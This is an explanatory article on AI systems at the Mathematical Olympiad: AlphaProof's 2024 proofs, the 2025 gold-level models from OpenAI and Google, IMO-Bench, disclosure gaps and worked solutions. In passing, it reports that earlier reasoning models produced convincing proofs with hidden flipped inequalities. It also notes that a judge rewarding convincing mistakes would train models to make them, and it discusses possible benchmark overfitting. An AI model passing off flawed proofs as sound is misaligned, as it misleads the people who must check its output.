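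3. If the sequence has stopped changing by then, M also divides the next term, and so it divides aⁿ + b. But aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b, so ab + 1 divides b + 1. This is possible only if a = 1. Exchanging the letters gives b = 1.

With a = 2 and b = 3, for example, M is 7. The fifth term is the greatest common divisor of 35 and 245, which is 35, and the sixth is that of 67 and 731, which is 1. Starting with the fifth, 7 divides every sixth term but never the one after it, so the sequence cannot become constant.

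Chen motivates M by letting n = −1, although the problem doesn't allow it. The two expressions become 1/a + b = (ab + 1)/a and 1/b + a = (ab + 1)/b, which both have the numerator ab + 1. When Chen wrote the notes, nobody seemed to know a solution that avoided this number or its prime factors.

AlphaProof used it too, and Burnham found the proof close to one of the official solutions. But the steps come in an odd order. The proof first shows that a = b = 1 would follow if ab + 1 divided the greatest common divisor, and only then shows that ab + 1 does divide it. Kevin Lacker, another participant in the forum thread, suggested a reason for this habit. The search works backwards from the goal, using a tactic called `suffices` to replace the goal with a statement that would imply it. The finished proof then lists these statements in the order the search found them.

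Floris van Doorn, a Lean expert, noticed that the proof opens strangely, with induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. It then solves the entire problem in the base case, leaving nothing for the induction step. Van Doorn thought a student who wrote this would probably still get full marks, because IMO markers forgive nonsense if the right argument is also there.

Lacker compared the useless tactics to the pointless moves that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would play once its win was secure, because winning by one point counted as much as winning by 20. Myers suggested that they might mark the places where AlphaProof needed more computation, since language models sometimes do better when they produce filler before a difficult step. Nobody in the thread tested either explanation.

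### Problem 6 and the long case analysis

Problem 6 concerns functions that take rational numbers to rational numbers. It calls such a function f "aquaesulian", after the Roman name for Bath, if for every x and y at least one of these equations holds:

> f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y
> f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

Contestants had to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for a single such function. The answer is 2.

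The word "or" makes the problem unpleasant. Either equation may be the true one, so each use of the condition splits a proof in two, and ten uses can produce as many as 1,024 cases. A good human proof limits the splitting by establishing general facts about f. Chen gives a very short one, communicated by Abel George Mathew. Here x → y means that the first equation holds. The second equation is then y → x, so any two numbers are related in at least one direction, and x → x always holds.

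1. The function never takes the same value twice. If f(a) = f(b) and a → b, then f(a) + a = f(a + f(a)) = f(a + f(b)) = f(a) + b, so a = b.
2. Write v(r) for f(r) + f(−r). Suppose s → r, and apply the condition to the numbers s + f(r) and −r. After simplification, either f(s + v(r)) = f(s), which by step 1 means that v(r) = 0, or f(f(s)) = s + v(r).
3. Now take two numbers a and b for which v(a) and v(b) are not zero, named so that a → b. Step 2 gives f(f(a)) = a + v(b). Since a → a as well, it also gives f(f(a)) = a + v(a). So v(a) = v(b), and apart from 0 there is only one possible value.

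The function f(x) = ⌊2x⌋ − x reaches both values: v(0) = 0 and v(1/3) = −1.

In his 2025 preview for Epoch AI, Burnham describes AlphaProof's proof as a long, tedious case analysis that applies the given property over and over, without first proving general facts such as the one in step 1. None of the seven solutions to Problem 6 in the IMO's guide for markers looks like this. Burnham concludes that AlphaProof's most impressive result probably does not represent an important capability, because he expects such case analysis to fail on most interesting mathematics.

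This is almost what Daniel Selsam worried about in 2019, a procedure that earns points with proofs no one can follow. But AlphaProof's training didn't reward it for making proofs easier to follow. When Adam Topaz asked on the forum whether the system shouldn't get extra reward for shorter proofs, Lacker pointed out that the IMO gives no extra points for them either.

An unreadable proof can still be useful. Kim Morrison, a mathematician and Lean developer, described how researchers often suspect that a small statement is true and would help with a larger problem, but checking it may take days. A machine that could sometimes confirm such statements would save that time, even if nobody ever understood its proofs.

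### The snail that AlphaProof could not help

In Problem 5, Turbo the snail must cross a grid with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from the top row to the bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, it starts a new attempt from the top row, remembering what it has seen. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees Turbo reaches the bottom.

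The answer is 3, although trying each column in turn could take 2,023 attempts. Two attempts are not enough, because Turbo may meet a monster on first entering the second row and another on first entering the third. The following strategy always succeeds within three.

On the first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until it finds the monster there. If that monster is not at the edge, Turbo can pass it on either side, step down to the third row, move underneath it and go straight down the monster's column, which cannot contain another monster. The third row has only one monster, so it can block at most one of these two routes.

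If the monster is in a corner, say at the left end of the row, Turbo starts beside it and descends in a staircase, one cell right and one cell down at a time. Turbo either reaches the bottom or meets a second monster. If it meets one, every cell to the left of that monster in its row must be safe, and Turbo can reach those cells by the staircase it has already tested. On the third attempt, Turbo follows that path, walks left to the first monster's column and goes straight down.

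A child could check this strategy on squared paper, but Burnham reports that the DeepMind team took more than a day to state the problem in Lean. Myers warned that it would be easy to make a mistake in the formal statement without also formalizing a solution. The complete Lean solution he submitted to mathlib in November 2024 was longer than any existing formalization of an IMO problem in mathlib's archive or in Compfiles. His solution to Problem 3, a few weeks later, was even longer.

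Andy Jiang, a forum participant, was surprised that a computer would do badly at combinatorics, since it could simulate the game and try out strategies. Eric Wieser, a member of the AlphaProof team, replied that simulation can suggest a strategy but doesn't prove that the strategy works unless it covers everything the opponent might do. A computer would also be unlikely to find a different strategy by luck, because as far as Chen knows, every working strategy is a variation on the one above. That strategy depends on remembering which cells were safe as well as where the monsters were.

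Burnham groups Problem 5 with Problem 3, the other combinatorics problem. In Problem 3, a sequence starts with any finite list of positive integers, and each later term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. Contestants had to prove that the terms in at least one of the odd or even positions eventually repeat in a cycle. Chen's solution represents the sequence as towers of blocks and takes several pages to show how the towers grow. Burnham argues that neither problem seems solvable by grinding, and that contestants had to understand some deeper structure to make any progress.

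### Insight or search

To solve Problem 6, AlphaProof had to choose substitutions for x and y that would eventually close every case. No program could try every possible substitution, because there are infinitely many rational numbers and infinitely many expressions to use, so AlphaProof needed to have learned which ones were promising. It did not find the general facts that make most of those cases unnecessary.

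Problem 2 is better evidence of insight, because the solver has to think of using the number ab + 1. Burnham calls the proof reasonably human-like, but he sees it more as careful use of background knowledge than as creativity. He also found that o4-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, failed in about a dozen attempts without a hint but could write a valid proof in prose once he told it to work with ab + 1. Chen notes that the same trick solves Problem 4 of the 2005 Olympiad, about the numbers 2ⁿ + 3ⁿ + 6ⁿ − 1, where setting n = −1 gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 − 1 = 0. AlphaProof was trained on a million problems, so it may well have practised something similar.

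Specialists who commented when the Nature article came out disagreed on this point. In Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), the computer scientist Teodoro Calonge expected such systems to fail when a problem is not similar enough to those in their database. The mathematician Clara Grima took the result as a demonstration that a machine can have ingenuity, since Olympiad problems require a great deal of it and little background knowledge.

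The 2024 results fit Calonge's view somewhat better. AlphaProof solved the problems where a known trick or a long series of small steps was enough, and failed on both problems where people had to invent a way of picturing the situation. Lean may partly explain the failures. Problem 5 was hard to state in Lean. Myers found Problem 3 easy to state, but his Lean solutions to both problems were unusually long. Five problems are too few to tell whether AlphaProof lacked the ideas or was held back by Lean.

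The choice of problems also affected the medal. By Chen's ratings, only three of the ten most recent Olympiads had two combinatorics problems at least as hard as Problem 5. Burnham thinks AlphaProof was a bit unlucky. The same system might have won gold in another year without being any more creative.

### Three days and a human translator

Three minutes after Wieser announced the result on the forum, Buzzard asked whether one can claim a silver medal after spending three days on a problem. Wieser replied that there were probably other requirements too, such as being human and under 20.

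Students get nine hours for all six problems, while AlphaProof needed more than 60 hours for some individual problems, according to Scientific American. Gowers said that the students would undoubtedly have scored higher with that much time. He added that AlphaProof still went well beyond earlier automatic provers and that its times would probably come down. Burnham doesn't find the extra time particularly relevant, because he mainly wants to know whether a machine can solve these problems at all, and because engineers can usually make a working system faster.

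Both points are reasonable. The score of 28 points is a fair measure of what AlphaProof could eventually prove, but not a fair exam result, and Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't give enough detail to work out what that result would be. The company said that its systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others. The geometry problem, which they solved in seconds, accounts for seven points. Seven points would not have earned a medal, because most of the students solved both Problem 1 and Problem 4.

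The hand translation matters less, because it gave the system no part of any proof and left it to find the answers itself. The IMO Grand Challenge was always meant to supply the problems in Lean, though AlphaProof would have exceeded its time limit and broken its open-source rule. The AIMO Prize, by contrast, would not have allowed the translation.

Even so, Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI pioneer, told Science Media Centre Spain that formalizing the problems required considerable human expertise, and that the computing power involved would make the result hard to reproduce. The translators' choice of wording may also have affected AlphaProof's results. Myers likes to build up a statement from many small definitions, whereas Google DeepMind puts everything into the assumptions of a single theorem. The company did not release its versions of Problems 3 and 5, so outsiders cannot check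 whether a different wording would have given AlphaProof a better chance. A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a system that worked entirely in prose and contrasted it with the 2024 effort, which had needed experts to translate the problems and two to three days of computing.

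## The two gold-level language models of July 2025

OpenAI announced a gold-level score two days before Google did. On 19 July 2025, its researchers reported that an experimental language model had solved the first five of the six problems at that month's Olympiad in Queensland, Australia. Google's model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, solved the same five. Both models scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold.

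OpenAI published the model's proofs but no paper. It described the work mostly in social media posts and in Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Willison (2025) reproduced the posts at length in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Luong and Lockhart (2025) described Google's work in a blog post, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and a later paper covers the tests that guided it.

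| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Experimental reasoning model, unnamed | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
| Problems solved | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| Score | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Form | Official problem texts in, prose proofs out | Official problem texts in, prose proofs out |
| Tools | No tools or internet | None reported; "purely" natural language |
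| Preparation for the IMO | "Very little", by one researcher's account | A corpus of solutions, plus hints |
| Markers | Three former IMO medalists per proof | IMO markers |
| Announced | 19 July | 21 July |

Five students got full marks (Dawn, 2025). Only six of the 630 contestants fully solved Problem 6, and another 55 got partial credit, according to Willison. Epoch AI points out that the five problems the models solved were all easier than the hardest one AlphaProof had solved a year earlier.

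### The experiment of 2024

Google had been working on natural-language proofs for at least a year. The Gemini-based system it tested on the 2024 problems needed no translation into a formal language, and Google called the results promising.

Google's main entry in 2025, Deep Think, wrote its proofs in prose. Luong and Lockhart present this as a move from formal to informal mathematics, but they do not mention the 2024 experiment, so it is unclear how much of that system Deep Think reused. Many of the people behind Deep Think's result had worked on formal systems. Nine of the ten people who wrote the AlphaGeometry 2 paper are credited on the 2025 result, including Thang Luong, who led the technical work. Google also continued work on AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, and Luong and Lockhart expect the most useful systems to combine fluent prose with formal checking.

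### What OpenAI disclosed

The core team consisted of Sheryl Hsu, Noam Brown and Alexander Wei, who had developed the main technique. They told Sequoia Capital that the ideas had started to come together about six months earlier and that the push for the 2025 contest lasted only a couple of months. Colleagues were sceptical. One put the chance of gold at less than a third but declined to bet against the team because it would be bad for morale.

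The technique is a form of reinforcement learning for tasks that are hard to verify, such as Olympiad proofs, which Brown said take experts hours to grade. Wei said early signs of progress on such tasks excited the team. Neither said what scored the proofs during training. This is probably the most important missing detail, because a judge that rewards convincing mistakes will train a model to make them.

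The team also used far more test-time compute. Brown said that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, thought for seconds; Deep Research, its agent for writing researched reports, thought for minutes; and the new model thought for hours. Some of the extra computation ran in parallel. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the parallel computation had "a multi-agent component" but would not describe it.

That seems slightly at odds with a statement by Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), Tworek says that the model received "very little IMO-specific work" and ran without any special evaluation framework. Both statements can be true if OpenAI routinely runs its models in parallel and didn't build a scaffold for this exam, but outsiders can't verify this.

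On each contest day the team waited for the students to finish and the problems to appear online. On the first day they started the model at about 1 a.m. and Brown went to bed, while Hsu kept the systems running and Wei read the partial results. Brown could not follow the mathematics, but he could get a sense of the model's progress from its running commentary. The word "good" appeared often when an argument was working. On Problem 6 the commentary mostly contained "no progress" and "hard".

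They used a great deal of computing power on that problem, and the model returned "no answer". Brown was pleased, because mathematicians had complained to him that earlier reasoning models, when stuck, produced convincing proofs with a flipped inequality hidden in them. A response of "no answer" scores nothing in an exam, where partial work might get a point, but it is very useful to someone who has to check the output. This is a single problem, though, and Brown claimed only that the model reports failure more often than its predecessors.

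Brown said that the IMO had emailed OpenAI about a formal version of the contest, in Lean, about two months beforehand, and that the company declined because it was working on general reasoning in prose. Wei told Sequoia Capital that informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than can be formalized. Neither claimed that prose was now better than Lean for mathematics. When the interviewer suggested that informal checking could now match or surpass formal verification, Brown disagreed and said that a general model and a formal system might work better together.

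### What Google disclosed

Google describes Deep Think's method mainly as "parallel thinking", meaning that it explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before it answers. Luong and Lockhart don't give an example, but this might help with the many Olympiad problems that ask for the largest possible value of something. A solution must prove that no larger value is possible and construct a case that reaches the limit. If separate lines of thought find these two parts, combining them gives a complete proof.

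Google also trained this version of Gemini with new reinforcement learning techniques that could draw on more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Luong and Lockhart do not explain the techniques, but they thank about 50 experts by name for providing data and evaluations.

Google also gave the model two aids specific to this kind of exam: "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems", and general hints in its instructions on how to approach IMO problems.

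"Access" to the corpus could mean that the model trained on it or that it could look up solutions during the exam. Training on it would be ordinary preparation, since students also spend years studying old solutions. Looking up solutions during the exam would have given the model a resource that students did not have, since they cannot bring books. Brown said explicitly that OpenAI's model did not retrieve documents during the test. Looking up solutions would probably have made little difference to the mathematics, since the contest problems were new, but it would matter to the claim that the model sat the same exam as the students.

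### IMO-Bench

The Olympiad supplies few new problems, so Google made its own practice tests, a three-part collection called IMO-Bench. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests and credits them with a crucial role in the gold result.

IMO-AnswerBench consists of 400 competition problems with short answers, 100 each from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Experts altered the problems so that a remembered answer would not help. One comes from the 2017 Austrian olympiad, which asked for the largest value of x + y + z when x, y and z are positive and

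> 16xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)².

The altered problem asks for the largest value of a + b + c when a, b and c are the sides of a triangle and

> a²b² = 2(a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b).

The same argument solves both problems, although they look unrelated. Let x, y and z stand for the three brackets, in order. Then x + y = 2b, x + z = 2a and x + y + z = a + b + c, and the new condition becomes 32xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)², which is the old one with a different number. The product (x + y)(x + z) equals x(x + y + z) + yz, and the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the right-hand side is at least 4xyz(x + y + z). The sum x + y + z is therefore at most 4 in the original and at most 8 in the altered version. Both limits are attainable, so a model that recognizes the Austrian problem and answers 4 to the altered version gets no credit.

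In one of the cruder alterations, a combinatorics problem gained a set of 50 random integers and a quadratic function, both irrelevant to the question. All the models that Luong and colleagues tested scored lower after the changes.

IMO-ProofBench has 60 problems that need full proofs, which experts grade from 0 to 7. Half the problems are basic. The advanced half consists of five complete six-problem exams: three new ones written by IMO medalists, the 2025 USAMO, and an altered version of the 2024 IMO.

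The third part, IMO-GradingBench, contains 1,000 proofs with the marks that experts gave them, and asks the model to do the marking.

In mid-2025, several models could find the right answer to an Olympiad-style problem, but very few could prove it. The gold-level Deep Think scored 80.0% on the short answers, and the best model from another company, xAI's Grok 4, scored 73.1%. On the advanced proofs, Deep Think scored 65.7%, while the best model from another company, a more expensive version of Grok 4, scored 23.3%.

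The advanced scores are easier to read as exam results. This table converts the percentages into points out of 42.

| | Gold-level Deep Think | Public Deep Think | Grok 4 Heavy | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three new papers, average | 25.7 | 13.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 2024 IMO, altered | 32 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| 2025 USAMO | 29 | 22 | 32 | 8 |

The 32 points on the altered 2024 paper are the closest thing to a published score for Google's natural-language approach on the original 2024 problems. That score would have been enough for gold that year and is higher than the 28 points of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. However, solutions to the original problems had been online for a year by then.

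The new papers are the cleaner test, and the same model averaged just under 26 points on them, below the gold threshold of every Olympiad from 2022 to 2026. No student sat these papers, so their gold threshold is unknown, and Google may have allowed the model more computing power in the real contest. Still, the result suggests that the 35 points in July were partly due to a favourable set of problems.

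Grok 4 Heavy scored 32 on the USAMO and less than 5 on the new papers, which Luong and colleagues see as possible overfitting. The gold-level Deep Think has a much smaller gap between its scores, and they take this as a sign that it had not simply overfitted to a particular contest.

Google also built an automatic marker by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the attempted proof, a reference solution and a marking guide. Across 170 internal systems that Google tested while preparing for the Olympiad, the marker's average marks had a correlation of 0.87 with the experts' (1 would be perfect agreement). The marker is good enough to tell which of two systems is better, but it is less reliable for a single proof because it sometimes missed a serious logical error or gave too few marks to an unusual but correct argument.

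Marking proofs is much harder without the reference solution and the guide. On IMO-GradingBench, the gold-level Deep Think put only 50.2% of proofs into the right one of four categories, from correct to incorrect, and the best model reached 54.0%. A system that generates several proofs and has to pick the best one to submit faces this harder task, because it has no reference solution during the contest. Google has not explained how its model chose among its candidate proofs.

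*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) reports that a January 2026 version of Deep Think reached about 90% on the advanced proofs when it had enough test-time compute, up from the gold-level version's 65.7%. Aletheia, a research agent that uses Deep Think to write, check and revise solutions, scored slightly higher with less compute. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reproduces a ranking from 9 March in which Aletheia had 91.9% and DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model, had 61.9%, close behind the gold-level Deep Think.

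OpenAI's released models took a little longer. GPT-5 Pro scored 28.6% in November 2025, according to Luong and colleagues' leaderboard. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had 88.1% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 had 71.9% (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). Some of the rise may come from the benchmark leaking into training data, a risk Luong and colleagues acknowledged when they released it. But models also scored higher on the 2026 Olympiad, whose problems none of them had seen, than on the 2025 one.

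### How general were the models?

OpenAI stressed that its model was "general-purpose". Wei wrote that its score came from general reinforcement learning and test-time compute rather than "narrow, task-specific methodology". Brown, who had spent years on poker and Diplomacy systems, contrasted the model with those and other earlier game-playing programs, each of which could do only one thing.

This is plausible as a description of the techniques. In a post on X reported by The Decoder, Tworek said that the same reinforcement learning system was behind two other OpenAI results that week: ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and a narrow loss to a human in a programming contest. The agent used an earlier version of the system with an older base model. The system's use for such different tasks suggests that the method is fairly general.

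Brown also said that the team had spent several months collecting, curating and training on high-quality mathematical data, and the last two of those months were aimed at this contest. The claim that the team did "very little" IMO-specific work is an employee's judgement, and outsiders could not test the model on other tasks because OpenAI did not release it. Wei's evidence that the model had wider abilities still came from mathematics. It did even better on problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, than on IMO problems.

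Google claimed less than OpenAI did and disclosed more. Its model had theorem-proving data, a corpus of solutions, IMO hints and a benchmark built to imitate the IMO, and the 170 internal systems suggest a sustained effort to win this medal in particular. The model was therefore not "general-purpose" in the sense of having had no preparation for the exam.

Deep Think was more general than the systems of 2024. AlphaGeometry could not process algebra problems, and AlphaProof produced only Lean, while Deep Think was still a language model that could take any question. Google reports in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that a later version achieved gold-level results on the written parts of the 2025 Physics and Chemistry Olympiads. That version had months of additional development, so its results are better evidence about the approach than about the July model.

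The version of Deep Think that Google began selling in August 2025 was also noticeably weaker than the one that took the exam, and scored 37.6% on the advanced proofs. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google paid for, found that it was better than earlier models at using background knowledge and at precise computation, but showed limited creativity.

### The announcement and the marks

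The IMO had made arrangements with some AI companies, but not with OpenAI. According to Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate who had been in touch with people involved, company representatives met IMO officials on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July, so that the students would get attention first. Harmonic, which has a formal prover, also gave 28 July as the date.

OpenAI posted its result in the early hours of 19 July, after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. Critics accused it of upstaging the teenage contestants. Brown replied that the team had spoken to a member of the IMO board, who asked them only to wait until after the ceremony, and that they had done so. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, then said that Google had waited out of respect for the board's original request and had since received permission to publish.

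These accounts don't contradict each other, because OpenAI wasn't at the meeting and may never have heard of the later date. It would have heard if it had asked to take part, and I think its failure to ask is the fairer complaint, though a small one.

OpenAI had no arrangement with the IMO, so it hired three former IMO medalists, who marked each proof independently and had to agree on the score. The IMO's own markers, called coordinators, graded Google's proofs, and Luong and Lockhart state that the coordinators used the same criteria as for students. They also quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed Google's score of 35 points and called most of the solutions easy to follow.

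An online comment, apparently by one of the coordinators, cast doubt on any such "official" verification. The commenter described company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to assess proofs on the spot. This skips the usual step in which coordinators compare notes to keep the marks consistent. The commenter also complained that no formal rules governed the companies' participation. Companies can keep quiet about a bad result, although a student's zero on a problem is published.

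The comment didn't name the companies, so it may not describe how Google got its marks. According to Google's own footnote, the IMO confirmed that the submitted answers were complete and correct, but did not validate the system, process or model behind them. The official marking therefore establishes Google's score, but we have only Google's word for the exam conditions, and only OpenAI's word for its own.

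The scores are hard to dispute because neither company claimed any partial credit. Marking schemes matter most for incomplete solutions, where someone has to decide how many points a partial idea deserves. For example, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that received about 32 points at the 2026 contest from its automatic judges but 30 from the official markers. The whole difference came from the two problems the system had not solved.

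### Checking the published proofs

Both companies posted their five proofs online. OpenAI's are harder to read, and Wei admitted to Sequoia Capital that their style was "a little atrocious". The team considered having ChatGPT tidy them up but posted the originals for transparency. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, compared them to a talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances, whereas Google's could have gone into a textbook with little editing.

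Problem 1 makes a convenient sample. Take all points (a, b) whose coordinates are positive whole numbers with a + b ≤ n + 1, where n is at least 3. They form a triangle. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any of the triangle's three sides. If n different lines cover all the points, how many of the lines can be sunny? The answer is 0, 1 or 3, and the obvious proof goes like this:

1. The boundary of the triangle contains 3(n − 1) points. A line that does not run along a side passes through at most two of them. If n is more than 3, then n such lines cover at most 2n boundary points, which is too few, so at least one line runs along a side.
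2. That line is not sunny. Remove it together with its points, and the same problem remains with n − 1 lines and as many sunny ones as before. Repeat until n = 3.
3. With three lines and six points, it is easy to arrange 0, 1 or 3 sunny lines, and putting the side lines back extends these arrangements to any larger n. Suppose exactly two are sunny. If the other line runs along a side, it leaves three points, and no sunny line passes through two of them, so one point stays uncovered. If it does not, the side parallel to it still has all three of its points, and each sunny line can cover only one.

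A forum reader who had solved the problem this way found that OpenAI's model had used the same approach. Google's model had first proved a more general lemma, which also settles the case of two sunny lines. The reader wondered whether Google's model had been trained on an equivalent problem, but had no evidence for this. The reader also read both companies' proofs of Problems 4 and 5, and found that OpenAI's proof of Problem 4 repeated itself at length without making progress. In the reader's judgment, all six proofs would probably get full marks.

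### What the companies have not said

Published proofs don't show what it took to produce them. Terence Tao, a mathematician and former IMO gold medalist, made this point in July 2025 by imagining a human team under altered rules. The team leader might give the students several days, rewrite the questions, let all six work together, suggest promising approaches, submit only their best solutions, or quietly withdraw if none was good. Students who would struggle to win bronze under normal rules might then reliably win gold. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been public before the contest.

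Some of these changes clearly did not happen, since both companies report that they kept to the students' time limit and used the official wording. Others did happen in some form. Both models followed several lines of work at once, much like a team conferring, and Google gave its model hints. OpenAI could also have withdrawn quietly, since almost nobody knew it was taking part.

Neither company has published how many attempts its model made per problem, how it chose among them, the full prompts, or how much computing power it used, so it is unknown whether the companies submitted the best of many proofs. These details hardly affect whether a machine can write such proofs at all, but they are important for judging how much a gold-level result cost, how often the same system would repeat it, and whether one of the two models was better than the other.

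Moshkov and colleagues disclosed more about Nvidia's system than OpenAI and Google did about theirs, publishing its prompts, code, training data and model, along with an account of the competition run. For each problem, the system generated 384 attempted proofs and collected 16 automatic judgments of each. If no proof satisfied all 16, it revised the most promising ones, for up to eight rounds in total. The six proofs it submitted took about 707 million tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) and 1,464 hours of processor time, while the full run took 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 hours. OpenAI and Google have released no comparable figures for 2025.

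## How hard the 2025 problems were

Even if the companies had published every detail of their runs, the scores might say little about how good the models were. Five of that year's problems were fairly easy by Olympiad standards, and the sixth was among the hardest the contest has ever had. Greg Burnham made this case for Epoch AI less than three weeks after the announcements. His argument goes like this:

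1. Evan Chen's MOHS ratings put the five solved problems at 25 or lower and the unsolved one at 50.
2. AI systems could already solve problems at the level of the first five, so solving them shows a small advance at most.
3. No system had ever solved anything close to a 50, so failing to solve one rules out only extremely rapid progress.
4. The published proofs contain no kind of reasoning that earlier models had not already shown.

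Burnham attributed this to bad luck with the exam problems. He had warned in Epoch AI's preview, before anyone saw them, that some results could excite people even if we learned nothing new from them.

### A gap in the middle

| Problem | Subject | Task | MOHS rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | Cover a triangle of points with lines | 5 |
| 2 | Geometry | Prove that a line touches a circle | 20 |
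| 3 | Number theory | Bound the functions that obey a divisibility rule | 25 |
| 4 | Number theory | Find the possible starts of a sequence built from divisors | 15 |
| 5 | Algebra | Decide who wins a number game | 15 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | Tile a grid with as few rectangles as possible | 50 |

From easiest to hardest, Chen rated the 2025 problems 5, 15, 15, 20, 25 and 50, and the 2024 problems 5, 10, 25, 35, 40 and 45. The gap between the two hardest problems was 25 points in 2025, but never more than 10 from 2000 to 2024. The 2025 paper had no problems rated from 30 to 45, while the 25 earlier papers had 59, more than two a year. The only other paper without one was the 2001 paper, which had no hard problems at all. Chen had given a 50 only twice before, to the last problems of 2007 and 2020.

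A model that solves every problem rated up to 30 and a model that solves every problem rated up to 45 would both score 35 on the 2025 paper. On the 2024 paper, the first would score 21 and the second 42.

The students' results show the same gap as the ratings. Chen, who helped mark Problem 3, reports that the students ranked from 9th to 90th had all essentially solved five problems. Chen wanted to see how models would do on problems between the two extremes. According to the IMO, contestants earned 44% of the available points on average, compared with 38% in 2024 and 48% in 2022, so the paper as a whole wasn't exceptionally easy.

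### What models could already do

Burnham's main evidence for his second premise is a problem from the 2025 USAMO. Google announced in May that Deep Think had solved it, and Chen rated the problem 30, higher than any problem the models solved in July. Burnham had also looked at the models available in March, when the USAMO took place. They did badly, but he thought some, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, had most of the necessary ingredients and needed only minor improvements.

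"Already" covers a short period, however. Burnham tested OpenAI's o4-mini-high in an earlier post, *AlphaProof and the IMO*, and wrote that every reasoning model he had tried on the 2024 paper could solve at most the easiest problem. Someone who last checked in the spring would have learned a good deal from the July results. Burnham accepts this for readers who had not followed the field, and claims only that the news had arrived a couple of months before the medals.

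### Problem 1: removing a side

Problem 1 is about sunny lines, which are parallel to none of the sides of a triangle of points. The obvious proof repeatedly removes a side of the triangle and the line that covers it. Starting with ten points and four lines, for instance, one removal leaves six points and three lines.

A person can see the smaller triangle at a glance. Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, needs one sentence to say that you can keep deleting sides until n = 3. Google's model used coordinates instead, as its proof in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) shows:

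1. Suppose v of the n lines are vertical. The column x = a contains n + 1 − a points.
2. If the line x = a is missing, the vertical lines all miss this column, and each of the other n − v lines passes through at most one of its points. So n + 1 − a is at most n − v, and a is at least v + 1.
3. The vertical lines must therefore be x = 1, x = 2 and so on up to x = v, with none skipped. The same argument works for the h horizontal lines and for the diagonal ones.
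4. Remove all of these lines together. Subtract v from the first coordinate of each remaining point and h from the second. If k lines are left, all of them sunny, the points now form the standard triangle for n = k.

The subtraction in step 4 replaces the observation that the remaining points form a smaller triangle. Counting edge points, as in the obvious proof, then rules out any k above 3, and the case k = 2 takes only a few more lines of proof.

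Burnham found OpenAI's proof logically similar. He thinks both models used a longer argument because they lack spatial intuition, and he guesses that they needed more thinking time to find an algebraic substitute. The length of the proof is weak evidence for this, because Google's lemma does more than Chen's sentence and removes every side line at once.

The better evidence is that none of the released models solved Problem 1 when MathArena, a project that runs models on new contests, tested them. But this also counts against Burnham's fourth premise, because both experimental models solved the problem, and one couldn't tell from Chen's rating of 5 that it would be hard for a machine.

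### Problem 3: trying primes

Problem 3 is the hardest of the five by Chen's ratings. It concerns functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers and obey this rule for all a and b (^ means "to the power of"):

> f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a)

Contestants had to find the smallest c for which f(n) is never more than cn. The rule looks forbidding, but it holds for every a and b, so a solver can choose convenient values. Since it is about divisibility, primes are the obvious ones to try. The following proof combines steps from Chen's solution and Google's:

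1. Let a and b both be n. Then f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n). It also divides the second term, so it divides n^n. For a prime p, this means that f(p) is either 1 or a power of p.
2. Suppose f(p) is greater than 1, and let a = p. Then p divides b^p − f(b)^f(p). By Fermat's little theorem, raising a number to the power p does not change its remainder on division by p. So p divides b − f(b), whatever b is.
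3. If infinitely many primes have f(p) > 1, they all divide b − f(b), which must then be 0. So f(b) = b for every b, and c = 1 would be enough.
4. Otherwise, multiply the primes with f(p) > 1 together and call the product M. Any other prime r has f(r) = 1, so step 2 shows that M divides r − 1. But if M is greater than 2, then M − 1 has a prime factor r that is too small for this. For example, if the primes were 2 and 3, then M = 6 and r = 5, and 6 doesn't divide 4. So f(p) = 1 for every odd prime.
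5. If an odd prime p divided f(n), it would divide n by step 1. Let a = n and b = p. Then f(n) divides p^n − 1, so p does too, which is impossible. So f(n) is a power of 2.
6. Let a = n and b = 5. Then f(n) divides 5^n − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 5^n − 1 is four times the largest one that divides n. For n = 4, the numbers are 16 and 4, since 5^4 − 1 = 624 = 16 × 39. So f(n) is at most 4n.

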